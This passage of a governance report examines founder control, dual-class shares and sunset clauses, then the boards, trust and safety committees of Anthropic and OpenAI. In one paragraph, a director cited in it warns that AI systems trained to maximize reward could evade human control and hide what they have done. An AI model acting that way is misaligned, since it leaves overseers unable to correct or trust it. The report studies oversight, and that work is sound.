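| Nothing yet | 20% | 71.4% |
| Issues 100 new one-vote shares | 10% | 52.6% |
| Issues 200 new one-vote shares | 6.7% | 41.7% |
| Issues 200 new shares without votes | 6.7% | 71.4% |

Issuing 120 new one-vote shares would reduce the founders to exactly half the votes, and issuing any more would leave them with a minority. Selling their own shares reduces their voting power faster, because ten-vote shares usually become one-vote shares when somebody outside the founders' circle buys them. If the founders instead sold ten of their original 20 shares, they would cast 100 of 190 votes, or 52.6%, the same proportion as if the company had doubled its total number of shares by issuing one-vote shares.

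The 50.1% that Lichtenberg reports for Anthropic's founder share starts lower than 71.4% but does not move in any of these cases.

### Whether extra votes should expire

Bebchuk and Kastiel (2017) argue in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* that even people who support dual-class stock when a company lists should not want it to last forever. Their main example is Sumner Redstone, who controlled the media company Viacom through dual-class stock from 1990, when he was among the most successful people in Hollywood. By 2016 he was 93, and a lawsuit alleged that he could no longer speak coherently. Public investors owned about 90% of Viacom's equity but could do nothing. A settlement left Redstone in control, and no court ruled on whether he was competent.

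They argue that the benefits of founder control shrink with time, because the skills that suited a company at its listing may not suit it 20 years later, while the drawbacks grow as founders age, sell down their stock or pass their votes to heirs. The founders of Snap, which makes Snapchat, were 26 and 28 when it listed and could stay in control for 50 years. The second part of the argument is that the market will not correct this, because a controller has good reason to keep control. Suppose a founder with 5% of the stock could add $2 billion to the company's value by giving up the extra votes. The founder would gain $100 million, but would refuse if being in charge were worth more to them than that.

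Bebchuk and Kastiel therefore propose that extra votes end after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless shareholders with no ties to the controller agree to extend them. The Council of Institutional Investors, which speaks for pension funds and other large shareholders, asked the Nasdaq exchange to require a limit of seven years, with one possible extension of up to seven more.

Share prices give this argument some support, but only in the long run. In Ritter's figures, the 309 dual-class technology companies that listed between 1980 and 2024 returned an average of 42.7% over their first three years, against 19.7% for the 3,025 with a single class of shares. Compared with stocks of similar size and type, the dual-class companies returned 18.6 percentage points more and the single-class companies 2.4 points less. Outside technology, the gap between the two groups nearly disappears.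 Founders of the most sought-after companies are also the ones who can demand extra votes, so the votes may have had little to do with the returns.

Three years is too short to test a claim about decline. In a large sample of companies from 1980 to 2019, dual-class companies had a market value relative to assets 14% higher than similar single-class companies at the end of the year they listed. This premium faded and had become a discount by seven to nine years after listing, roughly as Bebchuk and Kastiel would predict. Results vary between individual companies. Tian (2026), in *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, notes that Warren Buffett and Alphabet's founders used supervoting shares to fund decade-long bets that paid off, but that such shares kept failing managers in place elsewhere.

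Not all opponents of a deadline defend permanent control. In a 2019 letter to Nasdaq, *Time-Based Sunsets and the Problem of Early Unifications of Dual-Class-Share Structures*, the R Street Institute called a compulsory seven-year limit "extremely unwise" because it would force some companies to equalise their shares too early. In *The Problem of Sunsets*, Fisch and Davidoff Solomon take no side on whether dual-class stock is good for a company's value, but object that a date is an arbitrary answer to worries about particular events, such as a founder selling most of the stock or handing the votes to someone else.

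A clause that specifies the event deals with this objection. Anthropic has such a clause, which ends its founder share when too few founders remain, but it would not have applied to Redstone, who never left.

Deadlines are also less firm than they look, because companies can ask to extend them. Delaware's courts have usually applied their strictest test to extensions, which requires the company to show that the terms were fair. In a recent case about the advertising company Trade Desk, the court instead accepted an extension because the company had followed a procedure meant to protect outside shareholders. *Extending dual class stock proposal* argues that neither approach is practical and that the original charter should set the conditions for an extension. Investors would then at least know those conditions when they bought shares.

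This literature hardly considers why the choice of date matters for an AI developer. If Anthropic had adopted a seven-year limit when it listed, its founders' voting majority would have passed to ordinary shareholders in November 2033, regardless of what its models could do by then or how much money a cautious decision might cost. Someone who trusts the founders would see this as the end of a safeguard, while someone who does not would answer that seven years is a long time to leave them in charge, and that a founder's judgement about danger can decline just as business judgement does. A clause that gave the votes to a guardian instead of ordinary shareholders might be better for safety, but the investors pressing for deadlines have not asked for one.

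### Zuckerberg at Meta and Musk at xAI

A founder who already has a majority of the votes can make it last longer, as Zuckerberg is doing at Meta. He owns about 13% of the company, but Rijo (2026), in *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions*, puts his share of the votes at 60.6%. According to Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026), a notice to shareholders, the company will create a class of non-voting stock on January 19, 2027, and give shareholders one new share for each share they hold. A committee of independent directors unanimously recommended the plan. Zuckerberg's holding companies, which had 56.1% of the votes, then approved it in writing, so Meta did not need any other shareholder's vote.

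Zuckerberg can sell all of his shares in Meta's new non-voting class, roughly half of his stake by value, without losing any votes. His share of the company could fall from 13% to about 6.5%, and he would still cast 60.6% of the votes. Meta can also use the stock to buy companies, recruit AI researchers and raise cash without diluting his voting power, as Hoffman (2026) explains in *Meta's new class of nonvoting stock lets Zuckerberg fund AI*.

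A proposed California tax on billionaires partly prompted Mark Zuckerberg's deal with Meta's board. *Zuckerberg strikes deal with Meta's board to stay in California* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the deal could help him pay the tax if he stays for eight years. *Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes* (Gioino, 2026) adds that a tax bill of perhaps $12 billion would otherwise have forced him to sell the shares that give him control.

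Selling shares would reduce Zuckerberg's vote, but only to about 58% if he sold a tenth of them. Based on the figures in Meta's notice, the company would have to issue about 1.2 billion new one-vote shares, nearly half as many as it has now, before he lost his majority through dilution. The plan matters more for the distant future, because without it sales and new shares would eventually have limited his control.

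Law360's *Meta Investors Say No-Vote Stock Plan Benefits Zuckerberg* reported that union pension funds and other investors sued Zuckerberg and Meta's directors in Delaware to halt the non-voting stock plan. They say he "has always been fixated with his control" (quoted in Dina (2026), *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan*). Such a suit can work. Facebook, as Meta was then called, proposed a similar class of stock in 2016 and dropped it in September 2017, days before a shareholder suit was due to go to trial. But this only preserved the existing structure, under which Zuckerberg already had a voting majority.

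Meta's policy on releasing its models has shifted even though Zuckerberg's control of the company is secure. In July 2024 he argued in an essay for releasing models openly, so that anyone can download and modify them. A year later he wrote that more powerful AI would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released this way. The shift may well have been sensible, but it happened without a change of control, and Zuckerberg could change his mind again.

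Musk's record at xAI supports the same conclusion. xAI began in 2023 as a public benefit corporation in Nevada and had dropped that status by May 2024, while he was in charge. It merged with his social network X in March 2025 and with SpaceX in February 2026, and he kept control after both mergers.

Around the time of the SpaceX merger, former employees told reporters that xAI paid little attention to safety. They may have grievances, but their complaints, if accurate, are evidence about Musk's priorities at xAI. The complaints don't show the merger's effect, because they describe what happened under Musk before SpaceX took over. xAI had published a framework for managing the risks of its models in August 2025, several months after its own deadline.

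### Founders who left for Microsoft and Google

Founders whose votes protect them from dismissal can still choose to leave. In a licensing and hiring deal, a large company recruits a start-up's founders and much of its staff, and pays for the right to use its technology. It buys few or no shares in the start-up, which continues under new managers. The founders give up control of the start-up and take senior jobs at a company where they have hardly any votes.

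In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff, including co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and reportedly paid about $650 million, chiefly for a licence. Suleyman, who had earlier co-founded DeepMind, became head of Microsoft's consumer AI business. Inflection's status as a public benefit corporation did not prevent the deal, because no law makes founders stay. Britain's competition authority decided that hiring the team amounted to a merger it could review, then cleared it because it saw little harm to competition.

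Inflection's White House commitments included having insiders and outsiders test its models before release. Those commitments still applied to Inflection after it lost most of the people who could carry them out. Under a new chief executive, the company turned to business software and stopped competing to build the most capable models, so the commitments had much less to cover. Microsoft had signed the same commitments, and its own policies now applied to the researchers it had hired from Inflection. Outsiders cannot tell whether those researchers went on testing models as carefully as before.

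Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters and companions, after leaving Google in 2021. They reportedly left after Google declined to release a chatbot they had built. In August 2024 Google rehired them with part of their research team and reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license the company's technology and buy out its investors. At least in 2021, Google was more cautious than the founders, which counts against the expectation that founders will be more careful than large companies.

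Character.AI's safety rules became stricter after the founders left. In October 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had died by suicide sued the company, its founders and Google over his conversations with a chatbot, which took place before the founders left. The company introduced a separate model for teenagers that December, and in November 2025 it barred people under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with several families. Lawsuits and pressure from regulators are a more likely reason for the stricter rules than the new managers caring more about safety than the founders did, and the founders would have faced the same pressure had they stayed.

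## Anthropic: the founders' votes and the trust that picks the board

Anthropic's seven co-founders are far harder to vote out than the founders of an ordinary start-up, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of the company's directors. This division of power took effect with the listing of November 19, 2026, and outside shareholders have almost no part in it. Its effect on safety depends mainly on who wins when the founders and the trust disagree.

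### The five classes of share

Anthropic divides its common stock into five classes, and the public can buy only one of them.

| Class | Who holds it | What its votes cover | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, ordinary shares | The public, the co-founders and other investors | All general matters, with one vote a share and 49.9% of the total between them | Yes |
| E, employee shares | Staff other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | No |
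| F, the founder share | A company that the seven co-founders own | All general matters, with 50.1% of the total | No |
| N, non-voting partner shares | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T, the trust share | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing four of the seven directors | No |

General matters include the election of the three directors whom the trust does not pick. Dario Amodei cannot cast the founder share's votes alone, because he is one of seven members of the company that holds it. If a majority of the remaining founders cannot agree, the share's votes are generally split in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders' votes (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

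The founders also have ordinary votes because their stock, roughly 10% of the company, is Class A, according to Lichtenberg. About a third of the company is non-voting stock held by Amazon, Google and a fund Anthropic set up, so the founders hold about 15% of Class A. That adds some 7 percentage points to their 50.1%. If they all vote the same way, they cast about 57% of the general vote and would still cast about 52% after giving away 80% of their stock.

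Stock can also pass to a charity while the votes stay with management. In *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, Rijo (2026) describes the 33 exhibits that Anthropic filed with its prospectus. They include two irrevocable proxies, under which Amodei votes the shares of two charities. The charities keep the value of the stock but cannot take the votes back. Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund also holds stock, 846.8 million Class N shares or about 5% of the company, but nobody can vote them.

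Class N shares generally convert to Class A when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon sold its whole 14.6% of the company to one such buyer, that buyer would have about 9% of the general vote, although Amazon had none. This would dilute the votes of other Class A holders, since the founders' 50.1% of the vote is fixed.

The employee shares could settle a dispute between the founders and the trust, because the founders need the staff's support to overrule the trustees. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) said the shares would serve as tie-breaker votes on some corporate issues. An employee who goes to work for a rival loses the shares.

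### The trustees and the directors they choose

The trust has five seats, and one was empty when Anthropic filed its prospectus. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in the summer of 2026. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who also advises the government on national security, joined in October.

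The trustees serve one-year terms and select new trustees "in consultation with Anthropic", as the company put it when Fontaine joined. The founders helped select the first trustees. Frazier, the law scholar who called the choice of trustees a gamble, told Stokel-Walker that the founders' involvement could help preserve the mission or raise questions about the trustees' independence. One-year terms make it easy for the trustees to drop a colleague who performs badly, but also one who keeps disagreeing with the rest.

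None of the four is an AI safety researcher, although Anthropic's prospectus lists AI safety first among the trustees' intended fields of expertise. The original trustees included Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on how to keep AI systems under human control, and Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND. Christiano left in 2024 for the American government's new AI Safety Institute, and Matheny left over a potential conflict of interest. AI Lab Watch complained that spring about Anthropic's failure to replace either of them, and said the trust was putting people without a background in AI safety on the board. Only Shah remains of the original five. Mowshowitz thinks the trust still looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

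The trustees' main job is to choose directors, and people who have run large institutions should be good at that, so the lack of a specialist among them may matter less than it seems. But trustees also have to judge whether the directors they chose are asking the right questions about a dangerous model. For that they depend on advice, much of which will come from the company.

*Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), lists three directors as trust appointees: Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The software executive Jay Kreps resigned from the trust's fourth seat in May 2026, and it was still empty in early October. Dario and Daniela Amodei and the investor Yasmin Razavi held the other three seats.

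The trust has made surprisingly little use of its right to appoint a majority of the board. It seems to have gained that right in late 2024, but its appointees appear to have first held a majority, four to three, when Narasimhan joined in mid-April 2026. Kreps resigned a few weeks later, leaving the board split three to three. Under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest, so Amodei's side had the deciding vote on most questions. The trustees could have ended this at any time by filling the empty seat.

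KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, says Anthropic is using its exemption from Nasdaq's rules on independent directors to put Daniela Amodei, its president and board chair, on the nominations and corporate governance committee. Narasimhan and Liddell make up a new safety and risk committee. The trust picked both directors, so the trustees have a more direct connection to safety decisions than the prospectus' general description of their role suggests.

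### How the power to override the trust changed hands

The trust could not elect most of the board when Anthropic created it in 2023. Morley and colleagues describe special shares that let the trustees elect a growing number of directors. The trustees would be able to elect a majority by May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic raised money so quickly that the funding condition was met first.

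Morley and colleagues called the stockholders' power to override the trustees "a kind of failsafe". The majority required was to grow as the trust gained power, because an untested body needs a way to correct mistakes early on but should become harder to change as the stakes rise. According to the Longterm Wiki, a reference site that uses AI to check its entries, the old certificate of incorporation required 75% of the voting power at first and 85% eventually. It also offered an alternative route that required 75% of the founders' voting stock.

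If abolishing the trust took 85% of the votes, anyone with slightly more than 15% could block it. Critics still worried that an investor could, in theory, acquire enough stock to abolish the trust, bring in managers who cared only about profit, and sell once the price had risen. One suggestion was to give each holder votes equal to the square root of their shares, so that an investor with 10,000 times as many shares as an employee would have only 100 times the votes. A large investor could get around this rule by spreading its shares among many companies.

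Amazon and Google were the obvious candidates for such a move. Anthropic said that neither owned voting shares, so they could not elect directors or count towards the supermajority. This answered the concern about those two companies well, but it did not show that the trustees could resist the shareholders who did have votes. Leaving out the partners' shares also gave everyone else's votes, including the founders', more weight.

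Anthropic published neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement to which the trust appeared to be a party, and which might have limited its choice of directors. A trust set up for a purpose has no individual beneficiaries who could sue the trustees, so someone else needs the right to enforce it. The trust agreement gave that right to the company and to groups of stockholders who had held large enough stakes for long enough, but not to members of the public, for whose benefit the trust exists.

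Another old provision limited the trust even when it had a majority of the board. An earlier version of the certificate required approval from either 61% of the directors or the director elected by preferred investors for certain matters, which Anthropic listed in an unpublished agreement. With three of five directors (60%) or four of seven (57%), the trust would also have needed the vote of the investors' director or one of the founders' directors. loops reports that this rule was gone from the certificate by October 2026, but suspects that an investors' agreement still gave the investors' director some powers.

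The last step came in September 2026, when Anthropic asked shareholders to approve extra votes for its seven co-founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. At Palantir, a data company, the three founders share a class of stock whose number of votes varies to keep them just short of half the total. Anthropic justified the change by calling its co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

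On October 7, loops called on Anthropic to publish the trust agreement. Nineteen days later, Anthropic filed agreements on the trust and on the founders' company as exhibits to the prospectus, which largely answers the complaint about secrecy. If Anthropic meant the trust to reassure the public, it could have published the trust agreement in 2023 instead of waiting for a stock market listing.

As Mowshowitz reads the 2026 documents, they also moved the power to overrule the trustees from a supermajority of stockholders to the founders and employees. Stokel-Walker likewise found that any change to the structure needs substantial agreement from several parties. There is therefore much less reason for AI Lab Watch's original fear that investors would remove the trust once it cost them money. But the trust is now less independent of the people it is supposed to oversee, because the founders run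 the company and the employees work for them.

Outside investors lost the most influence over the board when the company listed. Before the listing, preferred shareholders elected one director. Now the founders, with 50.1% of the votes, decide all three seats that the trust does not fill, so investors can no longer be sure of electing anyone. The trust still fills four seats.

### A buyer, a deadlock and a dispute

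An investor who bought 51% of Class A would own about a third of the company. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected before the listing, that would cost roughly $500 billion. The stake would carry only about 25.4% of the general vote (51% of Class A's 49.9%). As long as the founders agreed among themselves, they could outvote the investor in every general vote, and the investor could not elect any directors.

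If the founders deadlocked, the same investor would win, because the founder share's votes would split 51 to 49, like the Class A votes, giving the investor 51% of the total. The investor could then elect three directors and pass general resolutions, but the trust would still choose the other four directors. A smaller holding might be enough, because many shareholders never vote. If an investor had 35% of Class A and only half of the other shares were voted, the investor would win by 35 to 32.5 even if all those votes went against it.

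A deadlock is unlikely for now, because seven people voting yes or no can't split evenly unless somebody abstains. An even split becomes possible if one founder leaves, and again if three do. The rule would make a quarrel among the founders much more damaging to them, which gives them a strong reason to settle it in private.

The founder share also concentrates power as founders leave. Four of the seven founders can direct its votes today. If only three remained, two people could direct 50.1% of the general vote. The share would disappear only if five left and the number did not return to three within 90 days. The clause counts members of the founders' company, so a founder who had quit Anthropic would still count as long as the others allowed them to remain a member.

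With the founder share gone, Class A shareholders alone would elect three directors, and the trust would keep its four. The trust share has no expiry date. Directors would also serve three-year terms, with about a third of the seats filled each year, so a hostile shareholder could not replace the whole board at one meeting. Many companies once used staggered boards like this to resist takeovers, but most large American companies now elect every director each year. At Anthropic, the staggered terms would matter mainly for the three seats elected by Class A shareholders. A shareholder with a majority of Class A might need three annual elections to win all three, and would still be in the minority on the board.

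The trust would be at its strongest then, but the prospectus also covers the case where someone outside the trust obtains the trust share. Directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose, but those provisions are a weak substitute for the trustees because directors decide for themselves how much weight to give that purpose.

A dispute between the trust and the founders would be less predictable. If the trustees decided that Amodei was releasing models too fast, they could not order him to slow down, because under the prospectus they have no authority over daily management and strategy. But they could replace their four directors with people who shared their concern, and those directors could outvote the other three and dismiss him. The founders could not use their 50.1% to prevent this, because the founder share has no vote on the trust's directors.

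However, all four of the trust's directors would have to agree. If one sided with the founders, or if one of their seats was empty, the attempt would fail. The old tie-breaking rule did not let Amodei cast a deciding vote on his own dismissal, but he would not have needed one, because a motion fails on a three-to-three tie.

If the board did dismiss him, the founders could appeal to Anthropic's employees, who could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did in 2023. Unlike OpenAI's employees, they also have votes, which they could cast with the founders. The founders would probably win if most of the staff supported them, but the dismissal would stand if the staff supported the trust.

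The voting rules give the founders a reason to stay and contest decisions they oppose. If five of them left to start a rival, the founder share would end and the trust would control most of the board. Any employees who followed them would lose their special votes too. But the trust might then control a company that had lost the people who build its models.

Nobody knows how Anthropic's staff would vote. Some joined because of its safety mission and might support trustees who acted on clear evidence of danger. But employees also own stock, and their managers would oppose the trustees. The trustees would struggle most if their evidence was confidential or ambiguous, as evidence about a new model often is. OpenAI's directors lost their staff's support partly because they never convincingly explained their actions in public.

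A bidder for Anthropic would need the support of the trust's four directors, who could stop a merger at the board, and of the founders, who could stop it in the shareholder vote. Public shareholders could not force a sale that the founders opposed, however high the price, and would have little chance of blocking one that the founders and the trust's directors both supported. Once the founders were gone, the trust's directors would be the main obstacle to a takeover. A high price should tempt them less than it tempts most boards, because the trustees who choose them gain nothing from it.

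This makes Anthropic one of the hardest large companies to acquire in a hostile takeover. The structure protects the company's present leaders from outsiders much better than it protects the public from those leaders. It should reassure people who mainly fear an investor pushing for faster releases. But if the founders become reckless, the public has to rely on four trustees to act, and on the employees not to reverse the trustees' decision.

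### What the trust has done so far

The trust has elected directors and chosen new trustees, and it advises the board and the company's leaders. Nobody has publicly reported that it removed a director against management's wishes, or that its directors stopped or delayed a model. It may have had no reason to, or it may have changed decisions through private advice. The trust's main power is to fill four board seats, yet it left one of them empty for at least four months while Anthropic was rewriting its charter and preparing to list.

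The trustees have also begun to comment in public. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses the company against five goals, including solving the technical problems of AI safety, and Anthropic plans to publish one every year. Daniela Amodei writes in the foreword that she would not expect anyone to take the company's progress on faith. The company wrote the assessment, and the trust contributed a closing commentary of about two pages. An annual commentary gives the trustees a way to object publicly, which may be useful if they ever want the staff's support. It would carry more weight if the trustees assessed the company with evidence they had gathered themselves.

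Before the listing, Anthropic also had to give the trust advance notice of certain actions. loops gives two examples, the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares. The notice would let trustees ask their directors to intervene before someone else gained control of the company or a model. Neither example covers an ordinary release, in which customers use a model that stays on computers Anthropic controls or rents.

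The prospectus does not make clear who decides on a risky release, so the decision probably falls to management, and the trustees may act too late to stop it. They would have to learn about the danger, persuade or replace their directors, and wait for the board to meet and overrule the chief executive, while a release can happen in a day. The safety and risk committee could shorten the process if management had to bring dangerous models to it before release. A published rule requiring this would probably do more for safety than another change to the share classes.

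## OpenAI: the foundation's control and the safety committee's record

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI has a rule that lets a committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints the company's directors, stop the release of a model that management wants to sell. Two state attorneys general hold written promises about these powers. The committee has delayed models at least twice, but a serious security incident in July 2026 raises doubts about how closely the committee was watching.

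### From nonprofit to public benefit corporation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit without shareholders. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money for computing power, and capped what investors could earn. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the subsidiary. That board dismissed Altman in 2023 and then took him back.

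In 2024 OpenAI set out to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation. Its first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI is registered in Delaware and has its headquarters in California. The attorneys general of both states supervise charities, and both pressed OpenAI to change the plan. In a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the nonprofit would keep control of the new company and become a significant shareholder in it.

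The attorneys general had leverage because OpenAI needed their consent to restructure, and SoftBank, a Japanese conglomerate, had made half of a $40 billion investment depend on the restructuring. SoftBank completed its investment two months after they allowed the restructuring, according to Claims Journal (2026). The attorneys general no longer have that leverage, but they can still hold OpenAI to what it agreed to in 2025 or sue it under general law.

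Ellen Aprill, the nonprofit tax expert, told Stokel-Walker that the final terms offer stronger protection than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. But the restructuring removed the cap on profits. Not For Private Gain counts this as a loss because the cap limited how much influence investors would have if OpenAI became exceptionally powerful.

### The agreement with California, clause by clause

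In its *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with California Attorney General Rob Bonta, OpenAI made a series of promises, and Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring. Neither side can end the agreement alone, and disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

Clause 2 gives the foundation the power to appoint and remove the company's directors for as long as it holds its special Class N shares. The word "sole" applies only to appointing directors, and Not For Private Gain pointed out soon after the deal that the right of removal is not exclusive. Somebody else might therefore be able to dismiss a director whom the foundation wanted to keep. Shareholders with that power could put pressure on cautious directors, but only the foundation could appoint replacements.

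Under the same clause, investors cannot take the foundation shares away, but the foundation's eleven directors could vote to give them up.

Clause 7 requires the company to get the foundation's written approval before it agrees to sell material assets or enters a "deemed liquidation event", a term that in company charters normally covers a merger or a sale of control. The foundation can therefore block such a deal even if the price is high enough to satisfy other shareholders. The company also needs approval to change its stated public benefit or its governance guidelines, to issue more foundation shares, or to weaken the rights attached to them.

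The company also needs the foundation's approval to issue most new shares that carry a vote on directors. The exception is Class B shares, which it can issue without that approval to pay for an acquisition. Because the rule covers only shares with a vote on directors, the exception suggests that Class B shares may carry some such vote, perhaps on removal. This gap is minor as long as clause 2 reserves every appointment for the foundation.

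Clause 8 requires the company's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The foundation is itself a stockholder, so the directors must also disregard its wealth. Not For Private Gain put the foundation's stake at close to $200 billion in September 2026. If holding back a model cut the company's value by 5%, that stake would lose about $10 billion, and the directors would have to ignore the loss.

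The rule is weaker than it sounds, partly because nobody has published a definition of a safety and security issue, and partly because directors could use OpenAI's mission to justify a quick release. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks, benefits all of humanity. A director could sincerely argue that people benefit from having the model sooner, or that humanity is better off if OpenAI stays ahead of careless rivals. Clause 8 rules out profit as a reason for hurrying, but not these reasons.

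Critics also complain that OpenAI has taken safety out of its mission. Gioino (2026) reported that the company removed all safety language from its mission statement when it restructured. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) traced the wording through OpenAI's tax filings and found that the 2024 version replaced several sentences with one that does not mention safety. But a tax filing does not set the company's legal purpose. Clause 3 ties the mission to the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and the Delaware Department of Justice describes that mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of the technology. The shorter wording may reflect changing priorities, but it probably does not weaken clause 8.

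The Safety and Security Committee, covered in clauses 9 and 11, belongs to the foundation. A contract between the foundation and the company gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. It oversees how OpenAI both develops and releases models. Clause 11 confirms that it can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI must notify the attorney general before making any material change to this authority.

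Clause 19 requires the foundation to give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change in the company's mission, a material cut in the rights of the foundation shares, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The notice does not count until it includes all the material facts, and the attorney general can hire experts to examine the deal at the foundation's expense.

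An attorney general who is notified of a sale cannot veto it. They would have to persuade a court to stop it, and three weeks is not long to prepare such a case. Clause 19 also does not mention the simplest way to end the foundation's control, which is for its board to give up the foundation shares. That would almost certainly count as a change of control, but listing it explicitly would have left less room for dispute.

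Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, obtained much the same promises as a condition of not objecting. They matter mainly because a second official can enforce them. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. Members of the public cannot sue over how the company balances its duties, so they depend on these two officials.

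### Two boards with mostly the same members

Nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, and Bret Taylor chairs both boards. If the company's directors insisted on releasing a model that the foundation thought dangerous, six of the foundation's directors would have to vote to replace them. At least four of those six would also be on the company's board.

Both attorneys general knew about this problem, so they required the committee's chair to stay off the company's board and gave OpenAI a year to find at least one more director who would serve only the foundation. Directors who serve on both boards must also take yearly training in how their duties differ. The company's compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training, so the company helps train the people who are supposed to oversee it.

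For most of the year OpenAI added to the overlap between its two boards. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reported that the chief executives David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY joined both boards in July 2026. Not For Private Gain notes that both banks are big enough customers that OpenAI features them on its website.

Some directors have larger outside interests. The campaigners' *OpenAI Report Card*, published a year after the agreement, cites a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with the chip company Cerebras about two months after the restructuring. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held shares in Cerebras. Altman reportedly has no stock in OpenAI, but according to the report card he has stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with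 OpenAI.

The report card calls this "self-dealing", which goes further than its evidence, because a director's stake in a supplier does not show that OpenAI overpaid or chose the supplier for the wrong reasons. The stake does give the director a reason to want OpenAI to keep buying chips and power, and slowing down would usually mean buying less. Clause 8 forbids directors to consider such interests in safety decisions, but outsiders cannot check whether they comply.

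Paul Christiano became the second director to serve only the foundation on September 9, 2026, less than two months before the deadline. He also sits on the Safety and Security Committee and attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer. While working at OpenAI, he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's ratings of their answers. He was later one of Anthropic's first trustees.

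In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three years. He says these numbers express a personal belief and do not come from a precise model. He thinks the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined the board because he believes OpenAI could reduce it significantly "if OpenAI rises to the occasion".

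He starts from the possibility that AI systems will soon be able to do all the work of AI research. Better systems could then design still better ones, and within six months the field might make more progress in its methods than it has in almost a decade. He also worries that training systems to maximize reward could lead them to evade human control and hide what they have done, and he thinks recent incidents show that this danger is more than theoretical. Rapid progress would leave little time to correct the problem.

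The *OpenAI Report Card* describes the appointment as a likely public relations move because it came during an outcry over safety. That may be true, but a company that wanted a compliant director could have chosen someone less alarmed. Christiano writes that his joining is neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge developers by behavior and results that outsiders can verify. That standard would also be a fair one for the committee he has joined.

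### What the committee has done

The best evidence about the committee comes from its chair, Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Besides the two formal requests to delay models, he described many other times when the committee delayed a model by asking for information or more data before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the testimony, finds it encouraging but points out that the public does not know when or why the delays happened.

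This is more than anyone has publicly shown for Anthropic's trust. Kolter testified under oath, and a committee that regularly sends management back for more data is doing part of its job. But the committee's power gets a real test only when management wants to resist it, and by Kolter's account management did not. The delays may have been short, or management may have agreed that the models weren't ready. His testimony does not show what would happen if the committee stopped a model on which OpenAI's revenue depended.

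Under OpenAI's safety framework, Altman decides whether to release a model. The safety committee can stop a release, but it cannot make management release a model that Altman wants to hold back.

A harder case came in September 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its framework. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra within days. According to the Chinese technology report *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (CNMO科技, 2026), the committee had the final say over the release. It must therefore have approved the model or at least declined to stop it.

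That decision may have been sound. OpenAI had slowed its training in August while it worked on new safeguards, and it said Astra required stronger protections than earlier models. But the committee did not explain its reasoning publicly. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, also accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The committee could have made publication a condition of the release.

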